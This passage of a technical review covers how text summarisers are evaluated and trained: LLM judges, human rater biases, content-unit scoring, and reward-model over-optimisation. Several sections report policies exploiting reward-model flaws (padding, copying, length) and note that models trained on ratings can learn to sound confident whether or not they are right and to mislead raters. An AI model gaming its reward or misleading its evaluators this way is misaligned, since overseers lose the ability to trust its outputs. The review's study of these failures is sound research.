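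Labels can have a similar effect. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) gave judges two identical summaries, one labelled as written by a language model and the other as written by an older program. The judges declined to choose in 976 to 987 of 1,000 cases. But when the summaries differed, changing the labels shifted the verdicts, so a test with identical texts can miss the effect.

Removing the labels fixes that problem. To test for a bias toward confident wording, developers can make a summary sound more confident without changing its claims and check whether its score rises. Checking each claim separately against the source also reduces the influence of overall tone.

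### Sensitivity to the prompt

When Liu, Iter and colleagues replaced their detailed instructions with a simple request for a score, GPT-4's correlation with expert ratings fell from 0.514 to 0.479 on average and from 0.507 to 0.421 for consistency. Smaller models may vary more. For Llama-3.1-8B as a judge of the accuracy of government report summaries, Nguyen and colleagues report a tau of 0.22 in one table and 0.52 in another, presumably because the prompt or the scoring differed.

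Even the order in which the prompt lists the possible scores may matter. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) tests a remedy that rotates the list so that each score appears equally often in each position, then averages the judge's answers. A five-point scale needs ten orderings, so the judge must run ten times for each rating. The same method can also rotate the criteria when a prompt contains several.

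### Agreement with people and shared blind spots

There are strong practical reasons to use language models as judges. In the study by Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, people rated summaries of 1,820 texts, while five model judges rated summaries of all 11,499. With random sampling switched off, a model also gives nearly the same answer each time, and fatigue doesn't affect its ratings.

The judges also agreed well with people. Their rankings of the six summaries had a tau of 0.61 to 0.78 with the average human ranking, depending on the judge and the quality. On single pairs, they matched the human majority in 78.8% to 84.2% of cases for informativeness and 71.5% to 78.3% for coherence. To join the study, crowd workers needed a correlation of at least 0.65 with an expert on every quality, and only 167 of 787 candidates did. The statistics differ, and an average of several people is easier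 to match than one person, but these judges seem roughly comparable to a selected crowd worker.

However, a judge's average agreement with readers can hide a consistent fault. A judge that agrees with readers on 84 of 100 pairs might disagree on 16 close calls scattered at random, or on every pair in which one summary dropped a hedge such as "in some". In the second case, the judge would be useless for catching overstated medical findings.

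Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Three independent judges that are each right 80% of the time give a correct majority in

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

or about 90% of cases. Now suppose all three misread the same 10% of pairs and make independent errors on the rest. Each judge can still be right 80% of the time, but the majority is right in only 87% of cases, and no number of similar judges could raise it above 90%. Their unanimity on the misread pairs would look like strong evidence.

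A judge's results on one benchmark may not carry over to another. In *Reliability without Validity*, 11 of the 21 judges moved four or more places in the rankings between benchmarks. Developers therefore need some human labels for their own material to detect a judge's errors and correct its scores. The risk grows if they train a summariser on those scores, because the reward then misses the same faults the judge misses.

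### Judging a stronger summariser

Most of the high correlations come from judges that were much more capable than the summarisers. SummEval's systems date from 2020 or earlier, and the patent summaries came from models such as BART, Pegasus and GPT-3.5. Large differences in quality between summaries are easy for judges to detect. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, three small models preferred a language model's summaries to those of four older extractive programs in every comparison.

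Better summaries contain fewer errors for a judge to detect. *Large Language Models are Not Yet Human-Level Evaluators for Abstractive Summarization* reports that GPT-4 gave full marks for consistency to all 100 summaries by one system. Identical marks can't rank the summaries, even if some contain more errors than others. The judge's reliability also varied between systems. Across four other systems, its Spearman correlation for coherence ranged from 0.29 to 0.58.

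Nguyen and colleagues' rewriting loop also had little room to raise marks, because the first drafts already averaged between about 4.1 and 4.7 out of 5. The loop therefore changed few of them, and average marks rose by at most 0.5%. For the low-scoring patent drafts, accuracy rose from 3 to 4, which the paper reports as a 33% gain. But the loop rewrites a summary until its marks reach 4, so higher marks from the same evaluation are partly a result of the loop's design. Human evaluators preferred the rewritten summaries for coverage in 97% of cases, but for accuracy in only 62% and for clarity in 46%.

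Models of similar strength can judge one another usefully, as five did in the study by Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues. A weaker judge can also work if its task is easier than the summariser's. Checking whether a particular sentence supports the claim "The drug did reduce deaths" takes less skill than summarising a long trial report, so a small model can catch the claim if it is unsupported. Coverage is harder to break into small checks like this, because deciding which findings matter takes much the same understanding as writing the summary.

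## Human judgements as the yardstick

When human raters make mistakes, a metric tested against their judgements can score lower for being right. For example, if raters don't notice that "The drug eased pain in older patients" should say "some older patients", a checker that flags the sentence will look less accurate than one that passes it.

### Why raters disagree

Some disagreement is legitimate. One editor might prefer the nine-word reference about the drug trial, while another might accept six more words to include the pain relief. The same trade-off appears among the 12 summarisers that *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (Liu, Fabbri and colleagues, 2022) compared on CNN/DailyMail. GSum's summaries averaged 78 words and covered 44% of the facts in the reference summaries, while GLOBAL's averaged 56 words and covered 36%. Their ROUGE-1 scores were nearly equal. Which is better depends on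 how much the reader wants to read, just as the choice between A and D depends on whether the reader is a doctor.

Vague instructions add to the problem, because raters fill the gaps with their own criteria. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) collected human-written references and responses from four language models for summarising news, describing products and answering how-to questions. One group of crowd workers marked each response from 1 to 5 on whatever criteria they thought important. Another group checked for a list of errors before giving an overall mark. The first group put the model Falcon 40B slightly ahead of MPT 30B, by 3.79 to 3.76, while the second put MPT ahead, by 3.77 to 3.66. Falcon misrepresented the material it was given in 8.1% of responses and MPT in 3.1%, which may explain why the order changed. The differences in marks are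 small, but the second group's marks also followed the errors more closely in almost every case.

Raters may also judge a summary without going back to the source. Hosking and colleagues paid raters £0.60 to check each pair of responses and report median pay of over £13 an hour, so a typical pair took less than three minutes, including any time spent reading the news article when the task was a summary.

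Liu, Fabbri and colleagues tested how much the source article matters by having crowd workers rate summaries of 100 articles with and without the article. Across the 12 systems, the two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.93. Ratings also rose with summary length, with a correlation of 0.88 when raters had the article and 0.83 when they didn't. Raters without the article therefore preferred longer summaries almost as strongly, even though they couldn't know what a summary had left out. For raters with the article, the preference could reflect good judgement, since longer summaries often cover more of it.

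The same pattern appeared within individuals. Four raters each judged about 20 examples with and without the article. Their marks with the article had an average correlation of 0.40 with their own marks without it, but only 0.19 with other raters' marks for the same summaries. The sample is very small, but it suggests that personal taste influenced these ratings more than anything the raters had in common.

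### Counting content units

Liu, Fabbri and colleagues tried to reduce the role of taste by replacing the overall mark with many yes-or-no questions. First, the researchers split each reference summary into atomic content units, which are short statements of a single fact. Crowd workers then checked whether each unit was present in a generated summary. The score is:

content-unit score = units found in the summary / all units in the reference

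The resulting benchmark, RoSE, covers 2,500 documents from three datasets and about 22,000 summaries by 28 systems.

The drug-trial reference would give two units, "The drug did not reduce deaths" and "The drug did not reduce deaths in older patients". A contains both in different words and scores 1, while B contains neither and scores 0. Counting units therefore avoids ROUGE's worst mistake on this example. D also scores 1 if the rater understands its jargon.

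Raters agreed much more on units than on overall marks. The table measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

| What raters judged | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Whether each content unit is in the summary | 0.76 |
| Overall quality, without the article | 0.35 |
| Overall similarity to the reference summary | 0.27 |
| Coverage of the article's important content | 0.22 |

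Part of the gain comes from no longer asking raters to make the hardest decision, which facts matter, because the writer of the reference has already made it. The researchers wrote the units and acknowledge that other people might have split the references differently. They argue that this is fair because every system is scored against the same units, but units taken from poor references, like many in CNN/DailyMail, will still be poor.

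The score also ignores anything the summary adds. To discourage padding, a second version multiplies the score by a penalty for summaries longer than the reference:

penalty = e^((1 − words in summary / words in reference) / α)

The researchers chose the constant α so that the final score no longer depended on length. If α is 2, "The drug did not reduce deaths in older patients, but it eased pain in some" and "The drug did not reduce deaths in older patients and doubled their risk of stroke" both score 0.72. Both have 15 words, but the stroke risk is invented. A scores 0.89 because it is two words longer than the reference, while D, which is shorter, keeps the full score of 1. Content units measure coverage of the reference well, but faithfulness, tone and audience fit need a separate check.

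The choice of human test can reverse the results for both summarisers and metrics. Raters gave GPT-3 the highest marks among four systems when they compared its summaries with the article, but it came last when they compared them with the reference and when they counted units. GPT-3 also came first when raters had no article. Its summaries were on average the same length as those of BART, which scored lower, so something other than length appealed to the raters. Liu, Fabbri and colleagues warn that models trained on human feedback may be overfitted to this kind of open-ended rating.

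ROUGE-1 correlated positively with marks for similarity to the reference (tau = 0.84) but negatively with marks for coverage of the article (tau = −0.21). The GPT-4 judge from G-Eval easily beat ROUGE on SummEval, but it matched content-unit scores for single CNN/DailyMail summaries less well than ROUGE-1 did (0.27 against 0.47). The content-unit test favours ROUGE because both rely on references, so this result doesn't show that ROUGE is the better metric in general.

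Even with consistent raters, a human evaluation needs enough examples to detect differences between systems. Human evaluations typically cover 50 to 100 examples. Liu, Fabbri and colleagues estimate that 100 examples give only about a 20% chance of detecting a real difference between two systems that are one to two ROUGE points apart, and that 500 examples give about a 50% chance.

Later projects have tried to reuse these judgements instead of collecting new ones. *Towards Interpretable and Efficient Automatic Reference-Based Summarization Evaluation* (2023) trained models on RoSE to write the units and check whether summaries contain them. *PreSumm* (2025) used RoSE's scores to train a model that predicts how well systems will summarise a document before any summary is generated. Both depend on the reference summaries because RoSE does.

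### How assertive wording hides errors

Hosking and colleagues also tested whether style affects how many errors people find. They instructed five language models to respond either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or authoritatively, as if they knew it well. Crowd workers marked the errors without seeing these instructions. Because the instructions could change the real number of errors, the researchers checked a subset of the responses themselves. The table gives the percentage of responses marked as containing each kind of error, excluding refusals.

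| Style | Unfaithful, by crowd workers | Unfaithful, by researchers | False, by crowd workers | False, by researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 8.5 | 14.6 | 7.1 | 12.5 |
| No instruction | 5.0 | 15.2 | 4.3 | 20.3 |
| Assertive | 2.6 | 19.3 | 2.2 | 24.6 |

The assertive responses contained the most errors according to the researchers and the fewest according to the crowd workers. An evaluation based on the crowd workers' judgements would have rated the least accurate style as the most accurate.

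The researchers' percentages appear to be based on only about 50 to 60 responses per style (24.6%, for example, is 14 out of 57), so the real error rates of the three styles may differ less than they do in the table. Cautious responses also tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong. But the gap between crowd workers and researchers is too large to be due to chance. The results combine all three tasks, so it is uncertain how large the effect is for summaries alone.

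This was hard to detect from the crowd workers' agreement scores. In the earlier part of the study, agreement on factual errors was 0.64, which the researchers call good, but raters also agree when they all miss the same error.

A bad first impression can have the opposite effect. As an attention check, the researchers sometimes showed a response that a model had written for a different request. The raters correctly marked these responses as irrelevant. They also marked them as less factual, although their instructions said to judge facts regardless of the request.

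In the main style experiment, overall quality ratings correlated at 0.68 with how assertive the response sounded. This may be because good responses sound more confident, but a model trained on such ratings could learn to sound confident whether or not it was right. Some policies do learn to mislead their raters.

### One label for a whole summary

Most faithfulness benchmarks have only one human label per summary, "faithful" or "unfaithful". In *Averaging Bias*, published in August 2026, Zhang, Feng and Zhou tested whether raters follow the strict rule that one unsupported sentence makes a summary unfaithful. They had five language-model judges label each sentence separately, then compared the human label with both the lowest sentence label (the strict rule) and the average sentence label.

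With perfect raters and perfect judges, the human label would always equal the lowest sentence label, so their correlation would be 1. The correlation with the average would be lower. For summaries of M sentences, each faithful with probability p, it is given by

ρ² = M × p^(M−1) / (1 + p + … + p^(M−1))

For three sentences and p = 0.8, ρ is 0.89. If the average matches the human labels at least as well as the minimum does, the raters probably didn't apply the strict rule. The table shows the correlations for the most accurate judge, Qwen3-32B, and how many of the five judges had results that favoured the average.

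| Benchmark | Examples | Sentences per summary | Lowest label | Average label | Judges favouring the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 1,017 | 3.3 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 3 of 5 |
| AggreFact-Other | 644 | 2.1 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 5 of 5 |
| DiverSumm | 563 | 8.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 3 of 5 |
| HaluEval | 20,000 | 3.6 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 5 of 5 |

The judges' own mistakes could produce the same pattern, because they distort the minimum more than the average. Zhang, Feng and Zhou therefore calculated how many mistakes the test can tolerate. The limit was 17.5% of sentences for AggreFact-CNN and 32.2% for AggreFact-Other. For the other two benchmarks, any error rate below 50% was acceptable.

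To measure the actual error rates, the researchers labelled the sentences of 25 random summaries from each benchmark, 492 sentences in all, without seeing the judges' answers or the original labels. Every judge's error rate was below the limit. But on AggreFact-Other the researchers marked 54% of the sentences as unclear or as fragments, which left only 28. The worst judge's error rate there, 28.6%, matches 8 mistakes in 28 sentences. A sample that small has a margin of error of roughly 17 percentage points, so it can't establish that the true rate is below 32.2%, although the paper reports that the whole confidence interval is below that figure.

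The two benchmarks with the clearest results are also the least suitable. AggreFact-Other includes claims and answers to questions as well as summaries. Only about 4% of its texts in the researchers' sample mixed faithful and unfaithful sentences, and only such texts can distinguish the two rules. HaluEval pairs CNN/DailyMail reference summaries with false versions written by a language model, so its labels mostly record where a summary came from rather than a rater's verdict.

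On AggreFact-CNN and DiverSumm, the differences between the two correlations are well within the margin of error. But the researchers' simulations show that this doesn't rule out lenient raters. On DiverSumm, the two correlations would be equal even if 40% of the labels came from people who passed any summary in which at least half the sentences were faithful.

A direct check gives firmer evidence of mislabelled summaries. The researchers looked for summaries labelled faithful in which all five judges had flagged at least one sentence. These made up 2% of the summaries labelled faithful in AggreFact-CNN, 7% in DiverSumm, 14% in HaluEval and 40% in AggreFact-Other. The researchers reviewed up to 25 of these summaries from each benchmark and confirmed that 61 of the 78 sentences flagged by every judge were unfaithful. Some contained invented or overstated content, and others were website text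 that had ended up in the summary, like the Manchester United link in SummEval.

Raters may show "averaging bias" because they miss errors, although the name suggests that they notice errors and forgive them. Suppose each sentence in a three-sentence summary is faithful with probability 0.8, and a rater applies the strict rule but overlooks half of the unfaithful sentences. Even if the judge were perfect, the rater's labels would have a correlation of 0.63 with the average of its sentence scores and 0.62 with the minimum. Clearer instructions would help raters who are too lenient, but raters who miss errors need more time or a form that makes them check each sentence.

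Even sentence labels may be too coarse. Zhang, Feng and Zhou repeated the test on two datasets with human labels for single sentences. For every judge, the labels again matched the average score of the smaller claims better than the minimum score. If a benchmark's labels are lenient in this way, a lenient metric will agree with them better than a strict one and may rank higher for that reason.

### Review by journalists

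Specialists can catch errors that crowd workers miss. In October 2025, the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union published a study in which journalists reviewed AI assistants' answers to questions about the news and found at least one significant issue in 45% of them.

That figure comes from assistants that answered questions using sources they chose themselves, so it isn't an error rate for summaries. An answer could fail because the assistant relied on an outdated page or credited a claim to the wrong outlet. A program that summarises a supplied article has fewer ways to go wrong. The study is more useful here as an example of what editors look for, since a summary can repeat every fact correctly and still fail a journalist's standards for attribution or context.

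### People who check summaries of events they saw

Some summaries describe an event, such as a meeting, a medical appointment or an arrest, rather than a text. Someone who was there is the natural person to check such a summary, but reading it can change what that person remembers.

In *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation* (September 2026), Mattea Sim, Yael Eiger and Tadayoshi Kohno had ChatGPT and Gemini summarise two 25-second animated videos of a car hitting a pedestrian. The videos showed the same scene with a different road sign. Each model summarised each video five times, and each of the 20 summaries contained between seven and 21 errors, according to TecnoAndroid's *Riassunti IA, ChatGPT e Gemini riscrivono i ricordi di chi legge*. On average, the summaries left out 51.6% of the 19 details that the researchers considered central, and 19 of the 20 didn't mention the collision. The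 prompt had asked for everything important in at least 300 words, according to Centrum.cz's *AI vynechala v souhrnu videa polovinu klíčových detailů*, so lack of space is unlikely to explain the omissions.

The tested summaries were all of video, though The National describes these findings as applying to articles too. Twenty summaries of nearly the same scene are weak evidence of how often the models fail on other videos, and even weaker evidence of how often they fail on text, where the program doesn't have to recognise what is happening in a picture.

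In the memory experiment, 328 people watched a video and, one to two days later, read a ChatGPT summary that named either the correct road sign or an incorrect one. The researchers planted the error, so the experiment measures how people respond to it, not how often models make it. When asked which sign they had seen in the video, 83.6% of those who read the accurate summary answered correctly, compared with 44.8% of those who read the false one.

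TecnoAndroid's conclusion that more than half the misled readers acquired a false memory is too strong. Of the people who read the accurate summary, 16.4% also answered wrongly, and some people who had forgotten the sign may have relied on the summary despite the instruction to answer from memory. The accurate summary could also have reminded people of the right answer. Without a group that read no summary, we can't tell how much of the gap of 38.8 percentage points arose because the accurate summary helped readers and how much because the misleading one harmed them.

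Telling people that the summary came from an AI made no significant difference. Among those who read the false version, 46.3% answered correctly when they believed a program had written it and 43.4% when they believed a person had. Clubic's *L’IA vous fait croire à des événements qui n’ont jamais existé* describes this as a problem for the EU's AI Act, which relies on human overseers knowing that they may trust a machine too readily. But a label that only names the author is a weak warning, and a message that the summary might contain a specific kind of error could work better.

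A witness who reads a summary before recording their own account is no longer an independent check on it. If an officer reads a generated report of an arrest and then confirms that it matches what happened, some of the agreement may come from the report itself. The officer could write down the main facts before opening the report, or check it against the recording. Similarly, when doctors in evaluation studies rate summaries of their own consultations, their approval may overstate the summaries' accuracy. Raters who have the source can avoid the problem by rereading it.

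## What happens when a summariser is optimised against a reward model

A reward model reproduces its labellers' mistakes and adds new ones. Several experiments since 2019 have measured how far a policy can raise its reward score before its summaries get worse.

### From pairwise choices to a score

Stiennon and colleagues built their reward model from a language model that could already summarise, and added a layer that outputs a single number, r. For each preference pair, training lowers this loss:

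loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The function σ turns the gap between two scores into a predicted probability that a person will choose the first summary. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Suppose the reward model gives A, the clear summary of the drug trial, a score of 1.2 and D, the one full of jargon, 0.2. It predicts that 73% of labellers will choose A. The loss is 0.31 if the labeller chose A and 1.31 if the labeller chose D, in which case training narrows the gap.

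Only the difference between two summaries' scores matters, so adding 10 to every score would change nothing. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores so that the reference summaries averaged 0.

The gap reflects how often labellers agree, not how serious a fault is. If 73% of them choose A over D because of D's jargon, the best-fitting gap is 1. If some labellers overlook the missing "not" that makes B false, and 73% choose A over B, the best-fitting gap is also 1.

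### The penalty for moving away from the starting model

During training, the policy's reward for a summary is the reward model's score minus a penalty:

training reward = r − β × log(policy's probability of the summary / starting model's probability)

The average of the log term over the policy's summaries is the KL divergence, in nats. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty, and Stiennon and colleagues used 0.05 in their main runs.

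*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) gives a formula for the policy with the highest training reward. It multiplies the starting probability of each summary by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the starting model writes A 99% of the time and B 1% of the time, and the reward model mistakenly scores B 0.3 points higher. With β at 0.05, the formula multiplies the odds of B over A by e^6, or about 403, so the best policy writes B 80% of the time. B then has a penalty of 0.22, while A, which is now rarer than it was, has a bonus of 0.08. Together these cancel B's 0.3-point lead, so making B more likely would not increase the training reward.

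| β | Share of summaries that are false |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 80% |
| 0.1 | 17% |
| 0.2 | 4% |

A stronger penalty limits the damage from scoring errors, but it also limits improvement where the scores are right. The penalty doesn't depend on whether a summary is true. B differs from a faithful sentence by one word, so a starting model may write it fairly often, in which case the penalty for writing it more often is small.

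The penalty does preserve fluency. In one experiment, Ziegler and colleagues trained a model to continue passages from books in a positive tone, with a sentiment classifier as the reward. Without the penalty, it wrote strings such as "flowed instantly easily easily easily!" In another run, a bug reversed the signs of both the reward and the penalty. The text stayed fluent, but the model soon wrote only sexually explicit passages, because labellers had instructions to rate those very low.

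### A policy that learned to copy

Ziegler and colleagues also trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to summarise Reddit posts and CNN/DailyMail articles. Labellers chose the best summary from each set of four, and the largest runs used 60,000 labels for each dataset. While the policy trained, the researchers kept collecting labels and retrained the reward model 19 times, so that its training data included the policy's latest output.

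| | Reddit posts | CNN/DailyMail |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences the policy copied whole | 71% | 98% |
| Labellers preferred it to the reference summary | 96% | 84% |
| Labellers preferred it to a model trained by imitation | 97% | 80% |
| Labellers preferred it to the first three sentences of the source | 45% | 40% |

The researchers call these policies "smart copiers" because they skipped irrelevant openings. The Reddit policy copied the first three words of 28.3% of posts, but only 0.2% of posts that began with a word such as "hi" or "so". The model also skipped such openings before any training on feedback, so it may not have learned this from the labellers.

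The policy that copied wrote more accurate summaries than the model trained by imitation. The researchers checked 30 summaries from each dataset and found 26 of the copying policy's Reddit summaries and 29 of its news summaries accurate, compared with 8 and 19 for the imitation model. The instructions told labellers to mark down information that wasn't in the source but didn't mention copying, so a policy could score well by copying.

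Even so, a 96% win rate over human-written summaries is suspicious for a policy that mostly copies sentences. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labellers were mainly checking for copying because it was a quick way to confirm accuracy. On Reddit posts, a labeller and a researcher picked the same summary out of four only 38% of the time, compared with 61% for two researchers and 25% expected by chance. The final evaluation also used the same pool of labellers as the training data. The high win rate therefore shows that the policy had moved towards these labellers' choices, without establishing whether those choices were good.

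### Better labels and a better summariser

Stiennon and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the earlier project, tried to get better labels. They collected comparisons in large batches instead of continuously, which made quality easier to check. They also trained the labellers, answered their questions in a shared chat room and gave them regular feedback. On one set of pairs, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Choosing at random between two summaries would give 50% agreement, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones.

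A model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained using the resulting preference pairs, outperformed a model ten times larger that had only imitated the reference summaries. People preferred the smaller model's summaries to the references in 61% of comparisons, and the larger model's in 43%.

The 6.7-billion-parameter version did better still, but part of its lead came from the length of its summaries. The researchers estimated this effect by fitting a model that predicted people's choices from which system wrote each summary and the ratio of the two lengths, then setting the lengths equal. This lowered the summariser's win rate over the references by about 5 points, to about 65%. Length explained roughly a third of the gap between the feedback-trained and imitation-trained models at this size.

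The larger model trained on feedback also did better in separate ratings, earning full marks for overall quality on 45% of its summaries, compared with 20% for the imitation model of the same size and 23% for the references. Coverage improved most. On a measure based on word pairs that appear in the same order in the post, the policy's summaries overlapped with the source by 46%, slightly less than the imitation model's 49%, which suggests that it wasn't relying more on copying.

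The project left out an important comparison with a model trained to imitate good summaries, which labellers could have written in the thousands of hours they spent choosing between summaries. Stiennon and colleagues say this was too expensive to test. Their result shows that feedback beats imitating the summaries Reddit users wrote for their own posts, which is an easier baseline to beat than imitating summaries by a careful editor.

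### What the reward model got wrong

The reward model could detect some serious errors. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, so that it reported the wrong person doing something, the larger reward model scored the original higher 97% of the time. But it also had weaknesses that a policy could use:

- **Repetition.** Given a post's title once and the same title twice in a row, the larger reward model scored the doubled version higher in about 42% of cases. The smaller one did so in only 15%.
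- **A stock question.** The researchers added "What should I do?" to reference summaries of posts from a forum where people tell embarrassing stories and don't ask for advice. The smaller reward model scored the padded version higher in 66% of cases, and the larger one in about 25%. About two thirds of the posts in the dataset concern relationships, and many of those do ask for advice, which probably explains the error.
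- **Length.** Labellers edited summaries to improve them, and other people compared the edited version with the original without knowing which was which. The table shows how often each scorer favoured the improved version.

| | The edit shortened the summary | The edit lengthened it |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller reward model | 63.6% | 86.8% |
| Larger reward model | 66.0% | 89.2% |
| People | 76.2% | 88.6% |

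The paper's main text gives 62.6% instead of 66.0% for the larger model on shortened summaries, but the pattern is the same. People also favoured edits more often when the edits added words, which is reasonable if those edits supplied missing information. The reward models favoured the lengthening edits about as often as people did but favoured the shortening edits 10 to 13 percentage points less often, so their bias towards length was stronger than the labellers'.

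The policies' summaries tended to be near the maximum permitted length. The project aimed for summaries of fewer than 48 tokens (words or parts of words), which left little room to gain reward by writing more. A newsroom that trained a summariser without such a limit could expect a stronger tendency towards long summaries.

### Where further training makes summaries worse

Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies with weaker and weaker KL penalties to find out how far they could optimise against the reward model. Labellers compared each policy's summaries with the reference summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but with further optimisation, the reward model predicted more improvement while people liked the summaries less. Eventually the reward model's scores became negatively correlated with people's preferences.

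The researchers published samples from a policy that had moved 250 nats from its starting model. They describe the summaries as long, low in quality and full of idiosyncrasies, but still roughly faithful to the gist of the posts. Over-optimisation therefore doesn't always produce nonsense, and checking only whether a summary is on topic could miss the decline.

ROUGE was a worse optimisation target than a reward model. In best-of-n sampling with n up to 2,048, summary quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level when summaries were selected by ROUGE.

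ROUGE's falling agreement with labellers looks a little different beside the other scores. These figures come from pairs in which the same 6.7-billion-parameter model wrote both summaries:

| Agreement with a labeller | Imitation model | Feedback model |
|---|---|---|
| Another labeller | 71% | 60% |
| Larger reward model | 70% | 62% |
| Choosing the longer summary | 57% | 56% |
| ROUGE | 57% | 50% |

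Labellers also agreed less with one another about the feedback model's summaries, although that 60% has a standard error of 6 points. The pairs were probably harder to judge, which would explain part of ROUGE's decline. But ROUGE ended at chance, below simply choosing the longer summary. The reward model lost about as many points but remained useful, perhaps partly because its training data included summaries from earlier feedback policies.

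### Measuring the turning point

Tracing these curves with human labellers is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton replaced the labellers with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of texts, and they trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict its choices. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and used the gold model to measure the real effect. The policy followed a wide range of written instructions, so the results aren't specific to summaries.

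For best-of-n sampling, we can calculate the KL divergence without running anything. Rank every text the model could write by its proxy score, and let u be the share that scores lower than a given text. Best-of-n outputs that text n × u^(n−1) times as often as ordinary sampling does, because the other n − 1 samples all have to score lower. Averaging the logarithm of this ratio over the chosen texts gives

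KL = log n − (n − 1) / n

The KL divergence from the original policy is 1.2 nats for best-of-8, 3.2 for best-of-64 and 5.2 for best-of-512. Reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training that Stiennon and colleagues used, can move a policy much further. No practical value of n would reach 250 nats.

Gao and colleagues write d for the square root of the KL divergence and set the starting model's gold score to 0. They found that these curves fit the gold scores well:

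best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

Here α and β are constants fitted to each experiment, and β is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty. The constant α describes the early gain, and β describes how quickly it wears off. Setting the slope of each curve to zero gives its peak. For best-of-n, the peak is at d = α / 2β, where the gold score is α² / 4β. (A figure caption in the paper mistakenly gives α / 2β as the maximum score.) For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), where the gold score is βd.

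With invented values of 1 for α and 0.25 for β, best-of-n would give:

| n | KL | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 1.2 | 0.80 |
| 64 | 3.2 | 0.99 |
| 148 | 4.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.66 |

Best-of-8 gives most of the benefit, and the curve is nearly flat around its peak. A developer who stopped at 64 instead of 148 would lose almost nothing and save more than half of the computation. All of the improvement would be gone at twice the peak distance with best-of-n sampling, and at e (about 2.7) times the peak distance with reinforcement learning.

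The researchers chose the form of the best-of-n curve from data up to n = 1,000, and it still predicted the gold scores well when they checked it up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning curve has less support near the start, where its formula implies an infinitely steep slope.

Several of the other findings matter for choosing how to train a summariser:

- Larger reward models gave higher gold scores and a smaller β, so quality fell off more slowly. More preference pairs also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 pairs, reward models of every size were barely better than chance.
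- A policy of 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one of 1.2 billion, because it started out better. Its gold score peaked at almost the same distance. These were the only two sizes tested.
- A KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping earlier. It did not lead to better text at a given distance, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their training settings.

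KL divergence is also a poor basis for comparing the two methods, because reinforcement learning uses far more of it for the same gain. At equal proxy scores, the methods look much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. Stiennon and colleagues had found that people rated the two about equally at the same average reward.

### Why quality falls instead of levelling off

Random error in the reward model can't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both follow a normal distribution. Choosing texts with higher proxy scores then raises their expected quality by

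variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise)

for each extra point of proxy score. If the two variances are equal, half of every apparent gain is real. Progress is slower than the score suggests, but quality never goes down.

A decline requires errors that get worse as the policy moves away from the texts the reward model was trained on. Gao and colleagues give length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the training pairs, the reward model may keep giving higher scores to longer answers without limit. The policy then writes answers longer than any in those pairs, at lengths where extra words no longer help. They report seeing policies do this in other experiments, even when a short answer would have been better.

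Their gold model is still a model and can also misjudge answers, as one of their own examples shows. To the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", best-of-10 returned the obvious answer, "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. Best-of-100 returned a description of a tornado, which the proxy scored higher and the gold model scored at −0.34. Best-of-30,000 returned a definition of a pothole, which the gold model scored at 0.55, higher than "A sponge".

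The setup also simplifies the labels, because the gold model always marks its higher-scoring text as preferred, whereas human labellers often disagree. Because the gold model and the proxies share the same basic design, they may also share mistakes that people wouldn't make. The best evidence that the general shape holds for human readers is the earlier curve from Stiennon and colleagues, who used real labellers and summaries.

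### Training on preferences without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on preference pairs without building a separate reward model. It uses the formula for the best policy in reverse. If that policy multiplies each starting probability by e^(r/β), then its probabilities reveal the rewards:

r(preferred) − r(rejected) = β × (log ratio of the preferred text − log ratio of the rejected text)

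Each log ratio compares the policy's probability of a text with the starting model's. DPO puts the difference between the two log ratios, multiplied by β, into the reward model's loss and adjusts the policy directly. Suppose labellers preferred A to D and β is 0.1. To predict that preference with 73% probability, the policy has to raise the ratio of A's probability to D's by a factor of about 22,000 (e^10). DPO can therefore change a policy a lot to fit a modest preference.

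Over-optimisation also occurs in methods that have no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested DPO and related methods, and measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's answers to the human ones in the dataset. Gao's curve for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates with about half the typical error of a quadratic curve. The judge was again a model, so its biases could affect where the win rate peaked.

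In the same study, correcting for length during training changed the trade-off between win rate and KL divergence, but over-optimisation continued and may have got worse. Length appears to be only one of several features that a policy can exaggerate. It mattered most for smaller models and policies held close to their starting point, which relied more on simple features.

### Larger reward models

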